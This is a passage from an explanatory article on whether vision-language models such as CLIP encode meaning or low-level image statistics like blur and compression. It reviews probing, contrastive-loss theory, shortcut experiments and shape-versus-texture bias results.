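# Do vision-language models encode meaning or low-level image statistics, and what does prompt tuning change?

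## What does it mean for a vision-language model to encode semantics or low-level statistics?

A contrastive vision-language model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that learns from captioned pictures. Each network, called an encoder, turns its input into an embedding, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. Training moves a picture's embedding closer to that of its caption. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. People use its embeddings to label photographs, search image collections and detect computer-generated pictures.

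Captions mostly describe what a picture shows and seldom mention the camera or how heavily the file was compressed, so one might expect a vision-language model's embeddings to keep the subject and lose the rest. It is hard to tell whether they do, partly because "encode" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a model can encode blur in one sense but not in another.

### From captions to a classifier

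Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They searched the internet for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 words and phrases, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. The image encoder is either a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a transformer. A linear projection maps each encoder's output into a shared space, and the model scales every vector to length one, so the dot product of two vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them.

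Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs. For each batch the model computes the similarity of every image to every caption, $N \times N$ numbers in all, of which only $N$ belong to true pairs. The loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_j\cdot v_i/\tau)}\right]$$

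Here $u_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th image, $v_i$ is the embedding of its caption, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that the model learns along with its weights. A smaller $\tau$ makes small differences in similarity matter more. The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ from the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. The loss falls as true pairs become more similar than false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so a model that gave every candidate equal probability would start at a loss of about 10.4, the natural logarithm of 32,768.

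A model with this training can classify images without any further training on the task, which is why the procedure has the name zero-shot classification. Write a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and embed all the texts. Then embed the image and compare. With $u$ for the embedding of image $x$, $w_c$ for the text embedding of class $c$, and $C$ classes, the probability of class $c$ is

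$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(u\cdot w_c/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}\exp(u\cdot w_k/\tau)}$$

This function, the softmax, turns similarities into probabilities that add up to one. Radford and colleagues let the temperature multiply similarities by at most 100, and at that setting small differences in similarity become large differences in probability. If a picture has a cosine of 0.28 with the dog text and 0.25 with the cat text, the model gives dog a probability of about 95 percent and cat about 5 percent.

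The method works well on ordinary objects. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2 percent accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier trained on the benchmark's own 1.28 million labelled images. Accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt. A bare class name can be ambiguous, because ImageNet includes both construction cranes and the birds called cranes. Putting the name into the template "A photo of a {label}." added 1.3 points of accuracy, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5.

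In this formula, the text embeddings computed from the prompts act as the weights of a linear classifier, and the image embedding is its input. With only two classes, dog and cat, the label depends on the sign of $u\cdot(w_{\text{dog}}-w_{\text{cat}})$. The difference between the two text vectors is the read-out direction, and the component of an image embedding orthogonal to it cannot change the label.

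### One photograph, altered four ways

The semantic content of an image is what it shows. In a photograph of a brown dog leaping for a ball on a lawn, that includes the dog, the ball, the lawn, the leap, and the fact that the dog is after the ball and not the other way round. Low-level image statistics are properties of the pixels that can change while this content stays the same. If the photograph is blurred, saved again at low JPEG quality, shifted in colour or redrawn as a cartoon, it still shows a dog leaping for a ball, but the pixels change a good deal. Blurring removes high spatial frequencies, the fine detail where brightness varies quickly from one pixel to the next, and compression adds small blocky errors. Contrast, sensor noise and the traces of a particular camera are also low-level statistics.

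In *Visual Data-Type Understanding Does Not Emerge from Scaling Vision-Language Models*, Udandarao, Burg and colleagues (2024) draw nearly the same distinction, between an image's semantics and its "data-type". They also illustrate it with a dog, shown blurred, rotated and as a cartoon. Their category is somewhat wider than low-level statistics, because some of their 27 data-types change the content, for instance by showing several animals instead of one.

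The blurred and recompressed copies are easy cases, but the other two are harder because colour and texture are surface properties that people mention in captions. In *IntCoOp*, Ghosal, Basu and colleagues (2024) took 50 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and added to each prompt an attribute that a second model had extracted from the image, so that "tree frog" might become "green tree frog". This raised CLIP's image-text scores. Texture words can even help identify the object. In *Robust Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models with Mild Semantic Noise*, Gao, Zheng and Wang (2025) give "dark stripes" as a phrase that can change a description from cat to tiger.

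Photographic terms enter image embeddings in the same way. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) presents a method that rewrites an image embedding as a weighted sum of a few word concepts. For ordinary photographs, these concepts included "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw" as well as the names of objects. Udandarao and colleagues found a matching pattern when they asked models to name the data-type. The models did reasonably well on cartoons and sketches but struggled with rotation and added noise, even though adding noise is a much simpler operation.

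Colour and texture can be either semantic or low-level, depending on their role in the picture. A frog's green is part of the content, while a green cast over the whole frame from a badly set white balance is a low-level property, even though the two may produce similar pixel values. An experiment that shows a model responding to colour therefore does not show which of the two it responds to.

### Readable, close, decisive

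In the weakest sense, a model encodes a property if that property can be predicted from its embeddings. The usual test is a linear probe. The experimenter freezes the encoder, embeds images whose blur level (or JPEG quality, or camera) is known, and trains a linear classifier to predict that label from the embeddings alone. If the classifier beats chance on held-out images, the embeddings contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

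Probe results are easy to over-read. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the use of probes on language models and asked what baseline an accuracy such as 87.8 percent should be compared with. Chance is a poor baseline because even a network with random weights preserves much of the information in its input. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this on an untrained vision network, using pictures of a large letter built out of small copies of another letter. A linear decoder recovered either letter more than 60 percent of the time, where chance was 4.3 percent. Training the network to report one of the letters made the other harder to recover, but accuracy stayed above chance. We should therefore expect a probe to find some information about blur in CLIP's features, and comparing encoders is more informative than comparing one encoder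 with chance. A more flexible probe would not help much, since it may memorise its training labels. Belinkov cites evidence that linear probes are less prone to this.

In a stronger sense, a model encodes a property if that property affects which images have similar embeddings, so that blurred pictures sit near other blurred pictures whatever they show. This can be tested without a probe, by counting how many of an image's nearest neighbours share the property. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, did this with photographs from Flickr and found that, on average, 70 percent of an image's ten nearest neighbours in CLIP came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not. For the five other encoders they compared, the figure was between 53 and 59 percent. Subject matter may explain part of CLIP's figure, since people probably photograph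 different things with phones than with other cameras, but it should affect the other encoders as well.

In the strongest sense, a model encodes a property if that property determines its output. To test this, one changes the property while keeping the content fixed and checks whether the model's label changes.

Some made-up numbers show how far apart these meanings can be. Suppose embeddings had only three coordinates, and four images came out like this:

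| Image | Dog coordinate | Cat coordinate | Blur coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog | 0.64 | 0.48 | −0.60 |
| Blurred dog | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Sharp cat | 0.48 | 0.64 | −0.60 |
| Blurred cat | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Let the text "a photo of a dog" have the embedding (1, 0, 0) and "a photo of a cat" the embedding (0, 1, 0). The sharp and blurred dog pictures then both score 0.64 for dog and 0.48 for cat, so blur doesn't change the answer, even though a probe could read it perfectly from the sign of the last coordinate. Blur also dominates the distances between pictures, since the sharp dog has a similarity of 0.97 with the sharp cat and only 0.28 with its own blurred copy. If the blur coordinate shrinks to 0.1 in either direction, and the other two stretch to keep the vectors at length one, the blurred copy becomes the sharp dog's nearest neighbour (0.98 against 0.96 for the sharp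 cat). A probe can still read blur perfectly, but blur no longer determines which picture is nearest.

Changing the texts can change which property decides the label, even when the image embeddings in the table stay the same. If "a blurred photo" has the embedding (0, 0, 1) and "a sharp photo" has (0, 0, −1), the label depends only on the blur coordinate, and the species no longer affects it. Which property decides the output therefore depends on both the embedding and the read-out, so it makes little sense to ask this about the image encoder alone.

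Real encoders show similar gaps between the information that can be recovered from their representations and the information that affects classification. Ramos and colleagues resized images with four interpolation methods, whose differences hardly anyone can see. From the best contrastive models' representations, they could identify the method well above the 25 percent expected from guessing, yet the method mostly had no significant effect on classification by nearest neighbours' labels. They could also identify JPEG compression, which did affect those classifications. An earlier classifier, AlexNet, shows a gap for shape, which is on the semantic side of the distinction. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) examined AlexNet because it has a strong *texture bias*, a tendency to label an image by its surface pattern when shape and pattern disagree.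 A linear probe on its convolutional layers recovered shape 77.9 percent of the time and texture 65.6 percent, so shape was easier to recover even though the network's decisions favoured texture.

Newer models that answer in words are similar in this respect. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three of them yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scene contained a blue sphere. Probes on the models' internal activations recovered the sphere's material, the colours of background objects and the amount of noise in the image, mostly with near-perfect accuracy. The two scores for "yes" and "no" mainly contained information that could change the answer, including the amount of noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, suggests that information a model encodes but doesn't use in its answer may be left over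 from earlier processing.

If changing an image's blur changes its label, the embedding must have changed too, so any property that affects the label leaves some trace in the embedding. But a property can be readable from the embedding without affecting the label. Most disagreements over whether CLIP encodes meaning or low-level statistics get smaller once one asks which test produced the evidence, though some remain.

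### Where a prompt can act

Radford and colleagues also compared zero-shot classification with linear classifiers trained on full sets of labels. On most datasets, zero-shot classification scored 10 to 25 points lower. Both methods are linear, so much of the gap comes from the read-out, and the embeddings can support more accurate classification than the class texts produce.

Prompt engineering is meant to close the gap by choosing better words, either by hand or by search. For example, Radford and colleagues added "a type of pet" to the labels for a dataset of cats and dogs. Prompt tuning replaces words with vectors and adjusts them by gradient descent on example images, while the model's own weights stay frozen. CoOp, an early method, places these vectors in the text encoder's input. Gao and colleagues also add learned tokens to the image encoder.

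What prompt tuning can change depends largely on whether the prompt is on the text side or the image side. A text-side prompt leaves every image embedding unchanged, so it cannot alter what a probe can recover from them or which images are neighbours. It can only turn the read-out direction towards something the embeddings already contain. An image-side prompt changes the embeddings themselves, and may make a property easier or harder to recover.

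## Why would training on captions favour meaning, and why would low-level information survive?

CLIP learns its image embeddings from a loss that compares images only with captions. If a caption would read the same whether its picture was sharp or blurred, blur can't help the image encoder find the right caption, so one might expect the embeddings to lose information about blur. This argument explains fairly well why the embeddings contain semantic content, but it is less convincing about what they discard.

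### What image and caption share

A picture holds far more information than its caption, and the image encoder has to produce an embedding without the caption. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that the best it can do is encode what captions usually mention, which is mostly objects. They tested this with images of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, size, colour and a few other attributes. Every caption named the digit, and they changed how many of these attributes it also named while keeping the images the same. They also trained CLIP models on web images with altered captions. They conclude that the imbalance of information between images and captions causes CLIP's bias towards objects.

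Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, turned the general argument into a theorem. They assume that hidden variables, called latent factors, generate each image-text pair. Content factors $c$ are identical for the image and the text. Style factors $s$ influence both, but some of them change at random between the two, giving $\tilde s$. Each side also has factors of its own, $m_1$ for the image and $m_2$ for the text, so that

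$$x_1=f_1(c,s,m_1),\qquad x_2=f_2(c,\tilde s,m_2)$$

"Content" here means whatever the two sides reliably share. If every caption stated its picture's JPEG quality, JPEG quality would be content too.

The theorem concerns an idealised contrastive loss, which approximates the practical one when the number of wrong captions is very large:

$$\mathcal{L}(g_1,g_2)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_2)\rVert-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(g_1(x_1))+H(g_2(x_2))\right]$$

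Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the image and text encoders, and $H$ is entropy, which is high when an encoder spreads its outputs widely and evenly. Daunhawer and colleagues assume that $f_1$ and $f_2$ are smooth and invertible, that all factors are continuous, that $m_1$ and $m_2$ are independent of everything else, and that each embedding has as many dimensions as there are content factors. Any smooth encoders that minimise the loss then satisfy $g_1(x_1)=h_1(c)$ and $g_2(x_2)=h_2(c)$ for some invertible functions $h_1$ and $h_2$. The embeddings therefore retain all of the content and depend on nothing else, but may mix the content factors together.

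Roughly, this works because the first term reaches zero only if the image and text in every pair get the same vector. Camera noise does not affect the text, so the text's vector cannot depend on it, and neither can the matching image vector. The vectors cannot depend on style either, because style sometimes differs between the image and the text. The entropy terms prevent the encoders from giving every input the same vector, which would also make the first term zero.

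Daunhawer and colleagues then trained small encoders on computer-rendered scenes, each showing a coloured object under a spotlight. The texts always gave the object's shape and position. They named its colour from a randomly chosen palette, so the name matched the picture only loosely, and they never mentioned the object's rotation, the spotlight's position or the background colour. Probes recovered shape and position well from any embedding with more than three or four dimensions. They also recovered the object's colour when the embedding was large enough, but the factors that the texts never mentioned were mostly lost at every size.

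*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to captions that always omit certain factors or sometimes get them wrong. Under similar assumptions, the embeddings depend only on the factors that captions state reliably. The guarantee is weaker, because it allows two widely separated values of a factor to share the same embedding. In one experiment, the captions of real photographs mentioned only an object's colour. When the embeddings had two to four dimensions, probes could read the colour almost perfectly but did poorly on omitted factors such as shape and size.

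### Where web data depart from the theorem

These experiments used captions that followed fixed rules. Captions from the web break most of the theorem's assumptions:

| Assumption | Web data and CLIP |
|---|---|
| Image and caption agree exactly on the content factors | Captions leave things out and get things wrong, and differ in what they leave out |
| Image-only factors are independent of content | People probably photograph different subjects with different cameras |
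| All factors are continuous | Species and kinds of object are discrete |
| Each image and each caption determines its factors exactly | "A dog" fits many dogs, and heavy compression destroys detail |
| The embedding has one dimension per content factor | CLIP's embeddings have between 512 and 1,024 dimensions, and the number of content factors is unknown |

Cai and colleagues relax the requirement of exact agreement only for omissions that follow a fixed pattern, and leave the random omissions typical of web captions to future work.

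For low-level information, the independence assumption matters most. If blur is more common with certain subjects, a probe can predict blur better than chance from an embedding that holds only the subject. In a simulation by Daunhawer and colleagues, the embeddings explained none of the variance in style factors that were independent of content, but 87 percent when content partly caused them. Such correlations can't explain everything that probes find in real encoders, though. When Ramos and colleagues tested for traces of JPEG compression, they assigned the compression settings at random, so a picture's subject gave no clue to its setting.

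There is also a gap between the idealised loss and the one that CLIP minimises. Cai and colleagues warn that the two need not have the same minimisers, and a short calculation shows how they can differ. Let every image embedding be

$$u=\cos\theta\;a+\sin\theta\;b$$

where $a$ is a unit vector built from directions that captions use, and $b$ is a unit vector that records blur and compression and is orthogonal to every caption embedding. The angle $\theta$ is the same for all images. For any caption $v$, the similarity is then $u\cdot v=\cos\theta\,(a\cdot v)$, so storing the low-level information shrinks all similarities by the same factor. Lowering the temperature from $\tau$ to $\tau\cos\theta$ cancels the shrinkage exactly and leaves the loss unchanged. With $\cos\theta=0.8$, 36 percent of each embedding's squared length would record low-level information, and a temperature of 0.016 instead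 of 0.02 would make up for it. The distance term in the theorem's loss, by contrast, would count $b$ as an error.

CLIP's temperature cannot fall below 0.01, and once it reaches that floor, storing blur can increase the loss. Above the floor, if the captions leave some directions in the embedding unused, the loss neither rewards nor penalises storing blur there. Whether a trained encoder keeps it then depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the course of training. The small encoders mostly dropped what the captions left out, but a large encoder trained on web photographs may not.

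### Any cue that tells pairs apart

Some low-level information also helps the model match images to captions. At the start of training, when every caption in a batch is equally likely, a cue that ruled out half of the captions would lower the loss by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The reduction would be the same whether the cue was an animal in the picture or the graininess of the sky.

Captions do sometimes mention how an image was processed. Cai and colleagues counted how often captions used each of 146 terms or their synonyms in LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. The average colour term appeared in 2.16 percent of captions and the average object term in 1.63 percent. Terms for post-processing, such as "sepia", "desaturated" and "tilt-shift", averaged 0.0118 percent. Across 400 million captions, that would be about 47,000 per term.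 The counts don't show how often people write "sepia" when the picture is sepia, which we would need to know to test the theory.

A cue can also help when no caption mentions it. Suppose a shop saves its product photographs at one JPEG quality and writes all its captions in the same clipped style. An encoder that detected the compression could then rule out most captions from other sources. It is hard to measure how much CLIP relies on such cues, because web datasets don't label the information that an image and its caption share.

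To get around this, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, added their own cue to Flickr30k and MS-COCO, two datasets with five captions per image. They gave each image a number, which they pasted across the top of the picture in handwritten digits and added to the end of each caption. The number had nothing to do with the scene, but it was enough to match every image-caption pair. They then fine-tuned CLIP on these data and trained VSE++, a smaller image-caption model, from scratch.

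The test was retrieval, which means finding the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. Their score adds up six percentages, for a correct match among the top one, five and ten results in each direction, so the maximum is 600. With the numbers present at test time, both models scored perfectly. The table shows what happened when Bleeker and colleagues tested without the numbers:

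| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | Trained with numbers and a caption-reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 |

VSE++ had learned practically nothing except the numbers. CLIP scored lower than it had before any fine-tuning, so the new cue had displaced abilities it already had. When Bleeker and colleagues put numbers only on the images or only on the captions, where they couldn't help with matching, CLIP's score didn't drop and VSE++'s dropped slightly at most, so the earlier harm didn't come simply from digits covering part of the picture. They also varied how many different numbers were in use. With more numbers, more pairs could be identified by number alone, and the models did worse without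 them.

The last column of the table shows results with a second loss added, which requires the text embedding to hold enough information to reconstruct the caption's meaning. Adding it recovered part of what the models had lost. In a separate set of runs, another remedy, which perturbs the features the model currently relies on, raised CLIP's score on Flickr30k from 436.7 to 495.2 but did not help VSE++.

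Bleeker and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that contrastive training keeps too little information about the image. One caption for a harbour scene might mention boats and a red car, and another might mention boats and a car on a street. Encoding the street doesn't help match the image to the first caption, so they argue that the encoder will suppress it during that training step and eventually keep only the minimum needed for a single caption. This seems too strong, because the encoder produces the same embedding whichever caption it has to match, so over many steps it does better by keeping both the colour and the street. Bleeker and colleagues acknowledge that the loss has no explicit term for compression, and they rely on earlier evidence that training tends to suppress features anyway.

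The planted numbers are an extreme case, because no trace that a camera naturally leaves in an image identifies a single caption, and a row of digits is itself part of what a picture shows. The experiment does establish that the loss does not specifically favour meaning when an easier cue is available. But it tested retrieval, so we don't know whether a probe could still have found the scene in the embeddings.

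### The augmentation hypothesis

Caption matching may not reliably remove low-level information. Some encoders hold less of it than others, and the reason may be augmentation, the practice of distorting training images at random. Ramos and colleagues suggest this explanation after finding more traces of image processing in contrastive vision-language models than in self-supervised ones, which learn from images without captions or labels.

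The kind of self-supervised training they compared makes two copies of an image and crops and distorts them differently. It may, for example, shift the colours of one copy and blur the other. The loss penalises differences between the two copies' embeddings. If the encoder registers blur, the blurred copy gets a different embedding and the loss goes up, so training on such pairs pushes the encoder towards ignoring blur.

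CLIP's training matched each image with its caption, not with a distorted copy of the image. Radford and colleagues altered the images only by cropping them at random. An encoder could therefore still encode blur without penalty, as long as this didn't interfere with matching captions.

The comparison between the two families alone is weak evidence, because they also differ in their training data and losses. A proper test would train the same vision-language model on the same captioned images with and without heavy augmentation. Ramos and colleagues report such a test in a revised version of their paper. They used OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation of CLIP, to train models on YFCC15M, a set of about 15 million captioned images. One pair of runs started from scratch and another from a model already trained on a much larger dataset. The augmented runs added random colour shifts, conversion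 to greyscale and blurring.

Augmentation made linear probes much less accurate at recovering how an image had been processed. It also reduced the influence of processing on nearest-neighbour classification. The effect was smaller and less consistent for camera properties, which makes sense because colour shifts and blurring resemble editing more than a change of camera.

This supports the hypothesis for one architecture and a fairly small dataset, but augmentation can't be the whole explanation. SigLIP, a vision-language model with a different contrastive loss, holds less information about JPEG compression than other such models, even though its training used no heavy augmentation. It also learned from a different dataset, so a useful next experiment would train models with each loss on the same captions and with the same mild augmentation. Architecture may also matter, because convolutional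 ConvNeXt networks retained a lot of information about image processing after training on captions, and often after training on class labels too.

Heavy augmentation probably has a drawback for models that learn from captions. If it turns a photograph captioned "a red car" grey, the caption becomes wrong. By Cai and colleagues' reasoning, the embeddings lose a factor that often differs between image and caption. Using augmentation to remove an encoder's sensitivity to colour casts might therefore also weaken its ability to represent the colours that people describe.

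### From texture towards shape during training

Even with ordinary augmentation, the balance between low-level and semantic information shifts as training goes on. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed one OpenCLIP Vision Transformer through saved copies of its weights, from random initialisation to epoch 65, and took four measurements on each copy:

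- zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes;
- texture bias, on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, where the model had to choose between the two class texts;
- noise sensitivity, the proportion of CIFAR-100 accuracy that the model lost when the images contained Gaussian noise;
- agreement with human judgments of distortion, on TID2013, a database of distorted images with quality ratings from people. For each image, they computed the similarity between the embeddings of the original and the distorted version, and then correlated these similarities with the ratings.

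Accuracy rose throughout training. Texture bias, the accuracy lost to noise, and the agreement between embedding distances and people's judgments of distortion were all highest in the early epochs and then declined. Later in training, the model relied more on shape. The fall in agreement isn't surprising, because people mark down a noisy picture of a dog for the noise, whereas an encoder that has learned to recognise the dog gives the noise less weight.

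Hernández-Cámara and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism explains these changes, in which the model first learns low-level features and then moves to more abstract ones. The curve for human agreement correlated with the curves for texture bias (0.85) and noise sensitivity (0.84). These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they come from successive stages of a single training run, and any two quantities that fall over the same period will correlate, whether or not they have a common cause.

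The order of events fits the planted-number result about easy cues. Colours and textures are probably quick to learn and rule out many wrong captions, but a model needs shape to tell apart pictures with similar colours and textures. The study didn't test this explanation directly. A fall in texture bias also doesn't mean that the embeddings have lost the low-level information, since Ramos and colleagues could still read compression and camera type from fully trained models.

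## Do CLIP's decisions follow shape and meaning, or texture and surface appearance?

A fully trained CLIP model still holds information about image compression and cameras, but its labels may depend on other cues. Ordinary photographs can't show which cues it uses, because a photographed cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, and either might be enough to identify it. Researchers therefore make images that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

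### Pictures with two right answers

Robert Geirhos and colleagues published the standard set of such pictures, called the cue-conflict test, in 2019. They made the pictures with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. One, for example, has the outline of an aeroplane and a surface made of clocks. Each picture has a shape class and a texture class, both from the same list of 16 everyday categories. When scoring the test, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, leave out 80 of the 1,280 pictures because their shape and texture come from the same class, and use the other 1,200.

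CLIP takes the test by zero-shot classification, with one text for each of the 16 categories. If $S$ answers match the shape, $T$ match the texture and $N$ is the number of pictures, then

$$\text{cue accuracy}=\frac{S+T}{N},\qquad \text{shape bias}=\frac{S}{S+T}$$

Suppose a model gives the shape class for 480 of the 1,200 pictures, the texture class for 320 and some other class for 400. Its cue accuracy is 67 percent and its shape bias is 0.60. A second model gives 60 shape answers, 40 texture answers and 1,100 others. Its shape bias is also 0.60, but its cue accuracy is only 8 percent. Random guessing among 16 categories would have a cue accuracy of 12.5 percent, matching the shape about 75 times and the texture about 75 times. Shape bias alone therefore does not show how often a model recognises either cue, and a value near 0.5 can come from using both cues equally or from guessing.

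Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape, among those that follow either shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues report an average shape bias of 96 percent for ten human participants, about 60 percent for the CLIP model ViT-L/14, and 22 percent for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) report lower figures for two smaller zero-shot CLIP models, 57.5 percent for ViT-B/32 and 47.3 percent for ViT-B/16.

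CLIP is commonly described as shape-biased in comparison with other models. ViT-B/16 had a shape bias of 0.473, so it classified images by texture more often than by shape, but it used shape about twice as often as the ResNet-50 did.

These figures also depend on the class texts, so different wording or a tuned prompt can change a model's shape bias even though its image embeddings stay the same.

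### Size, patches and resolution

Tu and colleagues compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models and 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet with 127 other image classifiers. The zero-shot CLIP models had more shape bias than the other groups, including classifiers trained on labelled datasets much larger than ImageNet's usual training set. This was true of CLIP models with either convolutional or Vision Transformer image encoders. The convolutional result conflicts with Gavrikov and colleagues' summary of earlier work, in which they write that CLIP training raises shape bias in transformers but not in convolutional networks.

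Larger CLIP models don't necessarily have more shape bias. Tu and colleagues compared two models trained on LAION-80M, a set of 80 million image-text pairs. ViT-B/32 is a base-size network that divides images into patches 32 pixels wide, and ViT-L/14 is a large network with patches 14 pixels wide. ViT-L/14 had a shape bias of 0.54, 0.09 lower than ViT-B/32. Tu and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't explain CLIP's shape bias.

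The comparison also changes patch width along with model size, and smaller patches may make fine surface detail easier to use. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 have about the same number of weights, but in the zero-shot setting only ViT-B/16, which has the smaller patches, favoured texture. Other results fit this explanation less well. After fine-tuning on ImageNet at the same resolution, the two models had nearly equal shape bias. Among fine-tuned models with the same patch width, the larger had slightly more shape bias, with 0.51 for ViT-H/14 against 0.47 for ViT-L/14. These results don't separate the effects of model size and patch width, but neither effect seems large enough to close the gap with people.

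Input resolution has a clearer effect. Tu and colleagues compared seven pairs of CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, one model in each pair at 224 pixels and the other at a higher resolution. They call OpenAI's original CLIP training data WIT.

| Training data | Image encoder | Shape bias at 224 pixels | Shape bias at higher resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | ViT-H/14 | 0.51 | 0.42 (336 pixels) |
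| LAION | ViT-L/14 | 0.47 | 0.41 (336 pixels) |
| LAION | ViT-B/16 | 0.43 | 0.35 (384 pixels) |
| LAION | ViT-B/32 | 0.45 | 0.33 (384 pixels) |
| LAION | ConvNeXt-B | 0.38 | 0.31 (384 pixels) |
| WIT | ViT-L/14 | 0.45 | 0.39 (336 pixels) |
| WIT | ViT-B/16 | 0.41 | 0.35 (384 pixels) |

In every pair, shape bias was 0.06 to 0.12 lower at the higher resolution. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures stayed level or rose by a point or two, while accuracy on a version of ImageNet with altered textures fell in all seven pairs. This is probably because a larger input preserves more detail in textures like fur, grain and weave, which helps distinguish ImageNet's many similar classes, such as dog breeds. Training that rewards fine distinctions would then favour these details.

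Fine-tuning on ImageNet also reduced shape bias at both resolutions. Only one of the fourteen figures in the table is above 0.5, and Tu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models resembled classifiers trained on large labelled datasets. Further training on class labels can therefore remove much of zero-shot CLIP's extra preference for shape.

Training on LAION rather than WIT made little difference here, at most 0.02 for the same encoder and resolution, although fine-tuning may have removed a larger gap. The training data mattered more on ImageNet-X, which labels ordinary ImageNet photographs with what is unusual about each one, such as the object's pose, colour or texture. LAION models did better with unusual shapes, and WIT models did better with unusual backgrounds and poses.

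Results on ImageNet-X also show that a model that prefers shape need not do worse when shapes are unusual. Tu and colleagues checked whether each model did better on a factor, such as unusual texture, than its overall accuracy would predict. CLIP models did better than other classifiers on unusual textures and shapes, but worse on unusual poses and on objects partly out of view. If recognizing objects by shape traded off against recognizing them by texture, we would expect a gain on one of the first two factors and a loss on the other.

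### Does language cause the preference?

Since size didn't explain the difference, Tu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's shape bias may come from its objective of matching images with text. Their comparison can't confirm this, because CLIP was also trained on different images from the other classifiers. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, come closer to isolating the effect of language. They trained classifiers on the same images and class labels, with and without a frozen language model, and used no captions for individual images.

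Their explicit method turns a description of each class into a vector. For a batch of $N$ images, let $S_v$ be the matrix of cosine similarities between the images' features, and $S_l$ the matrix of similarities between the descriptions of their classes. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\frac{\lambda}{N^2}\,\lVert S_v-S_l\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. If the descriptions of cats and dogs are similar, the features of cat and dog pictures should become similar too. The implicit method adds no such term. It places a frozen block from a language model between the image encoder and the classifier, so that the features have to pass through it.

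Gowda and colleagues made cue-conflict pictures from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The ordinary classifier mostly followed texture, while both language-guided versions relied markedly more on shape. Both were also more robust when style transfer replaced the texture of test pictures, at three strengths. The implicit method raised accuracy on unaltered TinyImageNet only slightly, from 58.7 to 60.0 percent, so better overall recognition probably doesn't explain the change.

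It is less certain that the language itself reduces the influence of texture. The explicit method pulls together pictures of the same class because they share a description, whatever that description says, and this alone could produce the effect. Replacing the descriptions with arbitrary vectors would test this. The implicit method changes the architecture, and Gowda and colleagues trained those networks with a different optimiser. The study therefore makes the language explanation for CLIP more plausible, but mechanisms that have little to do with meaning could produce the same shift.

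### Objections to the test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the cue-conflict test on several grounds. Style transfer carries over colours and fragments of outline along with texture, so a boat with the texture of chairs can contain recognisable parts of chairs. The texture also fills the background as well as the object, so a network that pools evidence from all parts of a picture receives more evidence for the texture class, even if it has no preference for texture. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

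The first two flaws apply to every network tested, so they cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the ranking of models. A score of 0.473 isn't enough to be sure that ViT-B/16 relies more on texture than on shape, but the flaws don't readily explain why CLIP scores so far above a ResNet-50. The icons affect only the human results, and may exaggerate the gap between people's 96 percent and CLIP's 60 percent.

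Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. A model may classify an image by its texture when texture and shape conflict, because the texture is more prominent, and still need shape to recognise ordinary photographs. To measure reliance, they remove one cue at a time and record how much accuracy falls.

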